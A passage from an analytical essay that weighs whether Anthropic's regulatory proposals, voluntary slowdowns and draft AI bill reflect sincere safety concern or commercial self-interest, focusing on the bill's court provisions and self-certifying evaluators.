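The essays and frameworks are weak evidence because a proposal binds nobody, and a company can ask for a strict law while expecting Congress to do nothing. In September, Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, raised a further doubt in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a general slowdown would help it keep its lead. But Karpf also notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, which they would have had little reason to do if it had obviously been designed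 to hold them back for Anthropic's benefit.

The voluntary measures are better evidence, because Anthropic slowed itself without any guarantee that its competitors would follow. But they were small, and the company can end them whenever it likes.

The draft bill is the hardest of Anthropic's actions to explain by sincere concern alone. Hashim thought it was clearly the work of a company trying to protect itself after being targeted by a capricious government. That motive explains the role the bill gives the courts and its high bar for blocking a model. Anthropic had lost its two best models for more than two weeks because of an unexplained letter, so it had good reason to fear official discretion, and that fear is compatible with a real concern about AI.

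The aim of restraining a hostile official does not explain why evaluators would certify themselves. Lenient evaluators do nothing to restrain such an official, and they make the law cheaper and less demanding for the developers that pay them. Anthropic had warned about this problem in June and suggested several remedies, but the draft included none of them. Haste might explain the omission, as Amodei's talk of mistakes in execution suggests. If it does not, the omission is the clearest sign in the record that commercial interest shaped what Anthropic asked for.
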